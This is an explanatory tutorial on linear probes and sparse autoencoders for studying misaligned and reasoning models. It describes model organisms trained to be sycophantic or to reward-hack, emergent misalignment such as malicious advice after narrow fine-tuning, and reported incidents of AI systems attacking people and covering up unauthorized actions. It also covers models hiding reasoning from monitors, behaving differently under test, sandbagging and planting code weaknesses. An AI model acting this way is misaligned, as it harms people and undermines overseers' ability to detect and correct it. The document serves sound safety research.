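# Sparse autoencoders and linear probes as tools for studying misaligned models and reasoning models

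## Activations, misaligned models and reasoning models

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Researchers study a language model through its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on its way to each word. Two widely used tools for reading activations are linear probes and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, to tell the two apart. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained without labels. It learns to break activations down into a large set of recurring patterns, which researchers then try to name. Safety researchers often use these tools to study models that misbehave and models that write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer.

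### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and at each token it predicts the next one. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that suits studying its internal workings.

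The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP, which works on each token separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

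An activation is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer for one token. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A model with 50 layers and 5,000 numbers per list would produce 250 million numbers for a 1,000-token text.

Activations are hard to read because they contain so many numbers, and also because there is no particular reason why any one number, such as the 212th in a residual-stream vector, should mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space containing these vectors, and rotate every part of the model that reads from or writes to it to match. Every individual number would change, but the model would behave exactly the same. Researchers look for meaning in directions because the rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them.

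### Concepts as directions

A direction is a fixed vector in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions. An early hint came from word vectors, where the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman", as if a single direction represented the change of gender.

In a toy model with two-dimensional activations, the direction (0.6, 0.8) might stand for "the speaker is lying" and the direction (0.8, −0.6) for "the text is in French". Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles. A French text with a lot of lying in it might give the activation (3.8, 3.4), which is 5 times the lying direction plus 1 times the French direction. Neither coordinate corresponds to a concept by itself. To recover the 5, we multiply the matching coordinates of the activation and the lying direction and add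 the products: 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5. The same calculation with the French direction gives 3.8 × 0.8 − 3.4 × 0.6 = 1. These sums measure how far the activation extends along each direction, which researchers take as the strength of the concept.

Subtracting 5 times the lying direction from the activation leaves (0.8, −0.6), which still represents French but no longer represents lying. Researchers call this steering when they do it while the model runs to see how its behaviour changes.

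*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the general form of an activation h as the sum of one vector for each concept present in the input: h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

The toy model cannot store a third concept without overlap, because only two directions can be perpendicular in two dimensions. If "formal tone" lies along (1, 0), it overlaps with both existing directions. An activation made only of 5 times the lying direction is (3, 4), so its reading along the formal-tone direction is 3, even though it contains no formal tone. Real models have thousands of dimensions, where even randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular, but they also have far more concepts to store. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP typically has four times as many internal units as the residual stream has dimensions, and dozens of layers share the same stream.

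*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that a network represents every concept it uses as a direction, from a weak version, that it represents some concepts this way. The strong version is false, because researchers have found that models represent days of the week and months of the year in circles, and the numbers they use for two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support, including evidence from board positions, film-review sentiment and the latitude of places. But it is hard to see what could refute it, since a defender can respond to any counterexample by saying that the weak version doesn't cover that concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations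 they count as the same.

Researchers still rely on the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and a substantial fraction of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify probes, sparse autoencoders or steering. It is safer to check each time whether a given concept is a direction in the model being studied.

### Models that misbehave

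A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then train it further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions paired with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Both methods change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it computes, so both can change its activations on the same input.

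Researchers can also use either method to make a model worse on purpose. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that they can study it. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compared this to recreating a disease in mice to understand it. Making a model organism can take little training data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used about 20 examples to produce sycophantic models, which tell users what they want to hear, and about 1,000 to produce models that reward-hack, which exploit flaws in how a task is scored.

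Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to prompts unrelated to code (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, did not have this effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

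Researchers can study some misbehaving models without building them. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude models and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. His team now spends much of its effort investigating such incidents.

A big advantage of testing a tool on a model organism rather than a real incident is that researchers know the right answer. If they trained a model to deceive, they can check whether a deception probe detects the deception. After a real incident, researchers often want to know what the model was computing when it acted, but they have no known answer to check the tool's output against.

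Deliberately installing a flaw makes an experiment less realistic. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the 2023 post that made the case for this research, describes a spectrum. At one end, an organism shows only that a behaviour is possible. At the other, the behaviour appears even though the developers tried to avoid it, which is evidence about how likely it is. A commenter objected that an experiment with any "spoonfeeding" isn't very informative about what a model would do unprompted. That is probably too harsh, but a similar worry applies to readings of a model's internals. A probe that detects a flaw installed with 20 examples may be detecting traces of those examples, and a flaw that arose another way could look different inside the model.

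### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. The chain of thought is ordinary text that the model produces token by token. Everything it has written so far becomes input for the next token, so it can try an approach, find an error and start again.

Reasoning models give overseers a chain of thought to read, which older models didn't. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people can monitor it for the intent to misbehave, though some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Sometimes the evidence is obvious. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong or insecure answers, and the model occasionally described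 itself in its chain of thought as having a "bad boy persona".

Activations take more work to study in reasoning models. A one-token answer has one token's activations at each layer. If the model first produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning, there are activations for 2,001 tokens, and researchers must choose which to read or how to combine them. The reasoning text is also full of false starts and self-corrections, and may not resemble anything in the data used to build a tool.

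### Reasons to look inside

Lindsey makes the usual distinction between black-box methods, which use a model's outputs and its written chain of thought, and white-box methods, which inspect its activations directly. Probes and sparse autoencoders are white-box methods.

Black-box methods are easier and often enough. If a model deletes a company's backups, the harm is visible without a probe. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a summary of a UK AI Security Institute report based on 25 expert interviews, describes monitoring actions alone as a floor, which works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Many harmful actions are not obviously incriminating. For example, a model that deliberately plants a weakness in a large program can write the same line of code as one that makes an honest mistake.

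If the chain of thought is complete, it might show which of the two it was. But it may leave out whatever drove the answer, and models could get better at leaving things out. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitoring models through their written reasoning will become harder as they grow more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are already weakening.

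Testing a model reveals only the behaviour that the test brings out. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and when asked for quick ways to make money, the resulting model suggested robbing a bank. A tester who asked only about cars would have found the bad car advice but missed this. CSIS adds that short tests can miss what happens over long tasks, repeated exchanges or conflicting instructions. A model may also recognise the test and behave differently because of it, which Taylor says is already threatening the validity of some audits.

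White-box methods might help with all of this, since a model could hold the relevant information internally without acting on it or writing it down. But activations exist only for inputs that someone has run, so researchers can't use a probe to study a situation the model hasn't been run on. According to Taylor, developers are starting to use simple tools such as linear probes in some products, while more advanced techniques are still experimental and not ready for broad safety-critical use.

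### Four questions for any reading

A probe may give a model's answer a high score for deception, or a sparse autoencoder may show a pattern that someone has labelled "villain". Either result must pass four checks before it counts as evidence about the model, and passing one check doesn't mean it will pass the next.

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain information about a concept in linear form. Lee and colleagues define this precisely. For a given set of inputs, a model represents a concept linearly at a layer if some weighted combination of that layer's activation values, plus a constant, predicts the concept with an average error below a chosen tolerance.

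A probe's poor accuracy doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a small model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. The probes were 62–75% accurate at classifying the piece on each occupied square as white or black. Accuracy rose to 99% when they instead classified it as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The model had represented the board in both cases, but because the players take turns, "black" means "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no single direction could track color.

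An activation can contain information that doesn't affect the model's output. For example, a model translating a letter may encode information about the writer's age but never use it. Lee and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the presence of information with its use, when a probe can establish only that the information is available. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes in the way expected for that concept.

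People choose the names for directions, and a name can be broader than the evidence supports. Lee and colleagues mention two studies that both looked for "gender" in language models. One examined pairs of nouns such as "king" and "queen", and the other examined gender bias in sentences about, for example, a nurse. These are different things, so a direction for one may not be a direction for the other. The risk is worse with deception. If most of the deceptive answers in a training set happen to be short, or come from role-play, a probe can score well by detecting these surface cues instead of deception.

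A probe that works on one model and dataset may not work on another. GloVe, a well-known set of early word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on analogy puzzles of the king-and-queen type but below 30% on a larger and more varied collection. Even within one model, researchers found that the link from a country to its capital was linear but the link from a company to its chief executive was not. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. Fine-tuning changes the model and a long chain of thought changes the data, so a probe built on the original model's short answers needs to be tested again before it can be trusted on the fine-tuned model or on long reasoning.

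## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe turns an activation into one number, called the score:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot is the same multiply-and-add calculation we used to measure how far an activation extends along the lying direction. Training a probe means choosing w and b so that activations with some property get high scores and those without it get low ones.

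### Finding the direction

The simplest way to choose w is to subtract one class's mean activation from the other's. Suppose a model's activations average (1, 0) on honest answers and (3, 1) on deceptive ones. The difference, (2, 1), becomes w. The point halfway between the two averages is (2, 0.5). Its score, 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5, is a natural threshold. A new activation of (2.5, 0.2) scores 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 5.2, so the probe flags it as deceptive. Setting b to −4.5 would move the threshold to zero without changing which activations are flagged.

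The activation (3.5, −1.8) also scores 5.2, although it is some distance from (2.5, 0.2). Tsatsos (2026) explains in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that moving an activation perpendicular to w leaves its score unchanged. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 of them are perpendicular to w, and the probe doesn't measure variation along those.

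The other common method, logistic regression, converts each score into a probability between 0 and 1, then adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Unlike the class-mean method, it accounts for how spread out the examples are. If the second coordinate varies widely within both the honest and the deceptive answers, a difference of 1 between the averages is weak evidence, so logistic regression will give that coordinate less weight.

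When the two classes form round clouds of equal size, the class-mean direction is the best one. Otherwise the learned direction can do better. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), the learned direction detected harm with an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.741 for the class-mean direction. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Logistic regression usually penalizes large weights, and with only 100 examples per class, the strongest penalty made the learned direction almost identical to the class-mean one.

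### Choosing data, layer, tokens and threshold

A probe needs labelled contrast data, two sets of examples that ideally differ only in the property of interest. XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, comes fairly close for harmful requests because it uses the same alarming words in both classes, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Most datasets are less closely matched. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that the harmful prompts in one popular collection all ended with a full stop, while the harmless prompts in another typically didn't. A classifier using only punctuation could have separated them almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training.

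To choose a layer, researchers usually train a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on examples held back from training. Those examples should not be the final test examples, or the reported score will be too high. The choice can be unstable. When Tsatsos repeated the selection on eight overlapping portions of XSTest, the best layer for one Llama model ranged from 12 to 23.

Researchers must also decide which tokens to read, such as the last token of a prompt, the last eight, or every token of an answer. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction built from the last token with one built from the largest value each coordinate reached anywhere in the prompt. At the same layer of the same models, the two directions were about 73° apart, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. Researchers therefore risk error if they assume a model has a single harm direction.

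A probe's performance can depend on the text just before the point where the activation is read. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. This improved AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 0.04. On two of their three models, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

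If a probe reads many tokens, it has to combine their scores into one, which is called pooling. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token text score 8 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.08, so a short harmful passage barely raises the score. The maximum is 8, but a single stray token could produce the same result, and a longer text has more chances to contain one. As a compromise, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried averaging the scores inside a sliding window and keeping the highest average. With a ten-token window, the harmful passage would still score 8, while a lone stray token would score only 0.8. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, and the probe learns from the training data which tokens should count most.

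In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Attention pooling, which takes a weighted average over tokens, set off too many false alarms, and taking maximums instead helped. Training on long inputs gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much. Probes run over thousands of tokens of reasoning are likely to have the same problem with length.

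The last choice is the threshold, which may not work as well on new data. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. One remedy is to set the threshold using ordinary traffic from where the probe will run, for example at the score that only 1% of harmless cases exceed. This requires no examples of the bad behaviour.

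### Measuring a detector

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. Suppose three deceptive answers score 9, 6 and 4, and two honest answers score 5 and 1. There are six ways to pair a deceptive answer with an honest one, and the deceptive answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

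That makes AUROC convenient for comparing probes, but a monitor has to use some threshold, usually a strict one. Researchers often fix the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged) at 1% and report the recall (the share of bad cases caught). Llorente-Saguer found that a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 had a recall of 0.30 at that setting. Two ways of fitting a probe differed by 0.007 in AUROC but by 0.09 in recall.

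A 1% false-positive rate can be far too high when bad cases are rare. If 100 conversations in a million are bad, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of them but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

So an alarm from this probe would be very weak evidence against any particular conversation. The probe could still be useful as a first filter, because a slower, more accurate check would then need to cover only about 1% of the traffic. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

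### Decodable, represented and used

A property is decodable if a classifier can recover it from the activations. This doesn't show that the model uses the property, or even represents it, because the model may represent only something that usually accompanies the property.

High accuracy doesn't always show that the information came from the model, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the classic test for this. It studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, every word in the vocabulary was given a random tag, so that "cat" might always be tag 17 and "ran" tag 3. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag.

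A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the larger probe's was only 4.5, so the larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Random tags are still tied to particular words, and activations contain information about which word the model is processing, so the activations may contribute too. Researchers still use adapted forms of the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought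 into another run would work. Earlier activations worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

A probe can decode a property that plays no part in the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense was useless for the task. A probe still recovered tense from one network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to 60–63%, still above the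 50% expected by chance.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap in a modern language model that they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered both to a truth probe and to the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The first two figures were closer, at 12% and 8.5%, when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The probe's direction apparently combined features the model used to answer with others it mostly didn't use.

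*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in a vision model that counts objects. Altering some activations changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

### How a probe learns a surface cue

It is harder to say what representing a property "as such" requires. Harding proposes that a representation must be capable of being wrong in a way that helps explain the model's failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects that condition. In practice, researchers can at least run tests on cases where the property and its usual correlates do not occur together.

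Training does not favor the property over features that correlate with it, since any direction that separates the examples will do. Suppose the earlier probe, with direction (2, 1) and threshold 4.5, now detects harmful requests. The first coordinate measures blunt "how to" phrasing and the second measures harm. Both are higher in the harmful training examples, so the probe gives weight to both. A harmless request with blunt phrasing might have the activation (3, 0), which scores 6, so the probe flags it. A harmful request in ordinary phrasing might have the activation (1, 1), which scores only 3, so the probe misses it. The probe would seem very accurate in tests that left out requests like these.

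In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect malicious prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, but only 0% to 43% accurate on malicious prompts from other datasets. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged most of these cleaned prompts as malicious, classifying only 8–37% correctly. After GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. Individual words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

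Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The models themselves could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, classifying at least 96% correctly when asked directly. The evidence that the probes relied on surface cues is strong, though the cleaned prompts are a slightly imperfect test. The instructions to GPT-4o included "lauder clothes" as a harmless version of "launder money", and paraphrasing may have fixed odd wording as well as changing the structure.

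Better training data reduces this failure without eliminating it, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they call it inherent to probing. Their training data paired malicious prompts with ordinary instructions and questions, which differ in far more than harm. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where both classes contain alarming words. On prompt types held out of training, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.88–0.93, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. But on OR-Bench that advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

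Kale and Vishwanath tested the effect of training data more directly in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026). A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. On the standard detection test, a classifier that used only text lengths and the position in the conversation, with no data from the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98. Standard probes also flagged a median of 80% of conversations that matched ones with an injection but did not contain it, and 98% of harmless messages formatted like an injection.

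Kale and Vishwanath added both kinds of harmless case to the training data. False alarms fell to 17% and 11%, and the probes still detected nearly all plain-text attacks. In applications outside the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the probes detected only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probes. A control task would not have revealed the original problem. Position and formatting correlate with the real labels but not with random ones, so a probe that relies on them can have high selectivity.

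When a probe fails on new data, the model's activations may still contain the information it needs. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found that a deception probe trained on role-play had an AUROC of 0.61 on a model that was deliberately underperforming, while a probe trained on that behaviour reached 0.87.

### On-policy and off-policy data

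A probe can also give misleading results because of who or what wrote its training examples. On-policy data is text that the model under study produced. Off-policy data comes from another source, such as a different model or a person, including a researcher who writes the start of the model's answer. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Researchers use off-policy data because real misbehaviour is scarce, and they may have only a handful of bad answers among thousands of ordinary ones. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) found that adding positive examples generated by a language model could help about as much as doubling the number of real ones, though adding too many made the probes worse.

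A model reading a lie someone else wrote may not be in the same internal state as a model that has decided to lie. If all the deceptive examples are off-policy and all the honest ones are on-policy, a probe could also succeed by detecting text that the model would not have written. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tests probes using several methods, including on unsafe text that researchers inserted as the model's own output. It reports negative results for predicting harmful actions before the model takes them.

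Some probes trained off-policy, on text the model didn't write, still work on the model's own text. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes on synthetic reasoning about dilemmas and tested them on a model's own reasoning. The probes could not predict the model's decision before the reasoning began, and detected it only as it unfolded in the text. The synthetic reasoning was unusually close to the model's own because its writer had seen excerpts of that reasoning and a description of its style. A probe trained on cruder imitations might do worse, so the final test should use text that the model wrote itself.

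## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it compares with a probe

A probe can find only a property that someone has already thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to avoid this limit, since they need no labels. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation by combining a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will match a concept the model uses, including concepts nobody thought to look for.

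### Superposition

Many neurons (single units inside an MLP) respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply study a model's concepts by going through its neurons one by one. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

Overlap causes false readings, like the toy model's reading of 3 for formal tone, but these do little harm if few concepts are present at once. A model may need directions for the Byzantine Empire, the dangers of bleach and words that rhyme with "it", but hardly any passage involves all three. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the superposition hypothesis as an equation:

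a = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₘfₘ

Each f is a concept's direction, and each s is that concept's strength. For any activation, nearly all the strengths are zero. An SAE must infer both the directions and the strengths from the activations alone.

### Encoding and decoding

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation a into a list of strengths z, one for each dictionary entry:

z = φ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

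The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation, â:

â = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc contains a list of weights for each dictionary entry, and b_enc contains a constant, so each entry's score before φ has the same form as a linear probe's. The function φ then sets most of the scores to zero. Each column of W_dec is one entry's direction. The encoder subtracts a fixed vector, b_dec, at the start, and the decoder adds it back at the end. An SAE feature, also called a latent, is one dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on each activation.

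The three toy directions can serve as a small dictionary: lying (0.6, 0.8), French (0.8, −0.6) and formal tone (1, 0). Let W_enc use the same three directions, let b_enc be zero and let b_dec be (1, 1). If the activation is (4, 5), subtracting b_dec leaves (3, 4), and the scores are:

- lying: 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5
- French: 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0
- formal tone: 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3

The simplest φ, ReLU, replaces negative scores with zero, so here it changes nothing. The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (7, 5), which is wrong because it counts the overlap twice. If φ instead keeps only the largest score, the strengths are (5, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (4, 5), which is correct.

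If the text is also slightly French, the activation is (4.8, 4.4) and the scores become 5, 1 and 3.8. Keeping only the largest score loses the French, and so does keeping the largest two, because the false reading for formal tone is larger than the true one for French. Training can fix this by changing the encoder. A b_enc of −3.8 for formal tone would cancel the false reading, but it would also hide any real formal tone weaker than 3.8.

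Training adjusts all the weights and constants to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖a − â‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. On its own, this loss gives the network no reason to use few entries. One remedy is to add an L1 penalty, which makes the loss

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths and λ sets how much sparsity matters. Researchers usually hold each decoder direction at length 1, since otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. The other common remedy, TopK, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, as in the toy example.

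An L1 penalty also makes the strengths too small. With λ = 0.2, a lying strength of 5 rebuilds the first activation perfectly but has a penalty of 1.00. A strength of 4.9 has a penalty of 0.98 and an error of 0.01. Its total of 0.99 is lower, so training moves the strength from 5 toward 4.9.

Real dictionaries are much larger. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 numbers in each activation, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 entries, of which 80 to 320 were active on a typical token. Training each SAE took about 12 hours on one GPU and used 500 million tokens of text. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, includes dictionaries with about a million entries.

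### How features get their names

Training produces numbered entries without names. To name one, researchers usually run a lot of text through the model and look at the passages where the entry is most active. They can also compare its direction with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. A direction that raises the scores of "Paris" and "Lyon" may be related to France. This comparison works better near the end of the model, where fewer layers remain to transform the direction.

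A million entries are too many to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini received up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and wrote a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to guess which of 100 new passages would activate the feature. Half of the new passages activated it, so random guessing would score 0.50. Guesses about the fully trained SAE's features scored 0.90 on average.

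A feature's name is still a hypothesis even when it scores well, because it depends on which passages the labeller happened to see. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" that identified Italian examples in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.989, so the label had missed what the feature was detecting.

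Another of their features was labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, and it detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and not active at all on the French one. It apparently represented an English phrase, not the idea of a living room. A feature labelled "deception" could similarly respond to English words about lying rather than to deception itself.

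Average scores can also hide bad features. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noted that SAEs often contain features that are active on more than 10% of tokens and seem to have no clear meaning. These features contribute a lot to reconstructing activations, but they barely affect the average score because they make up a small part of the dictionary. The team recommends weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

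### What goes wrong with the dictionary

**Reconstruction error.** Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that an SAE's reconstructions capture. One of the better SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B reached 0.85, so its reconstructions missed the other 15%. Some of the information that reconstructions miss is useful to probes. Smith and colleagues found that probes trained on reconstructions did significantly worse on unfamiliar data than probes trained on the original activations. If an SAE has no feature for a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

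An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from known directions. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. Some directions appeared much more often than others, as concepts do in real text. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

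The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common directions. This is a problem for safety research because deliberate deception is presumably rare in the ordinary text used to train most SAEs. However, the directions in this artificial test occurred independently, whereas real concepts tend to occur together.

Korznikov and colleagues also used real activations to compare fully trained SAEs with partly random ones. In the most successful partly random version, each decoder direction had to stay within about 37° of its random starting point. These SAEs scored about the same as fully trained ones on labels (0.88 versus 0.90) and on a test of editing some facts, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing others (0.73 versus 0.72).

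That result is a little less damning than it sounds. A random direction starts nearly perpendicular to any given concept, so turning it 37° towards the concept is a substantial change. When the researchers froze the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell to about 0.6. Still, a high label score is poor evidence that a feature is a unit the model uses.

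A larger dictionary often divides one concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track a word's first letter. One Gemma Scope SAE had separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". This is fairly harmless as long as researchers notice both features.

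**Absorption** is harder to notice. Another Gemma Scope SAE had a feature that was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A linear probe could still read from the model's activation that "short" begins with S. The SAE held this information in a separate feature for the word "short", whose direction included a small "starts with S" component. When Chanin and colleagues switched that feature off, the model became much less likely to give S as the first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed its S component.

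This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1, two separate features would have an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Because "short" always begins with S, the combined feature never indicates an S wrongly, and the general "starts with S" feature can stay off for that word. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case like this one, and found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

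A general "deception" feature might similarly stay off when the model fakes test results, because a more specific feature for faked test results has absorbed that case. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, which seems to reduce absorption substantially. But it was one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of the directions in the artificial test.

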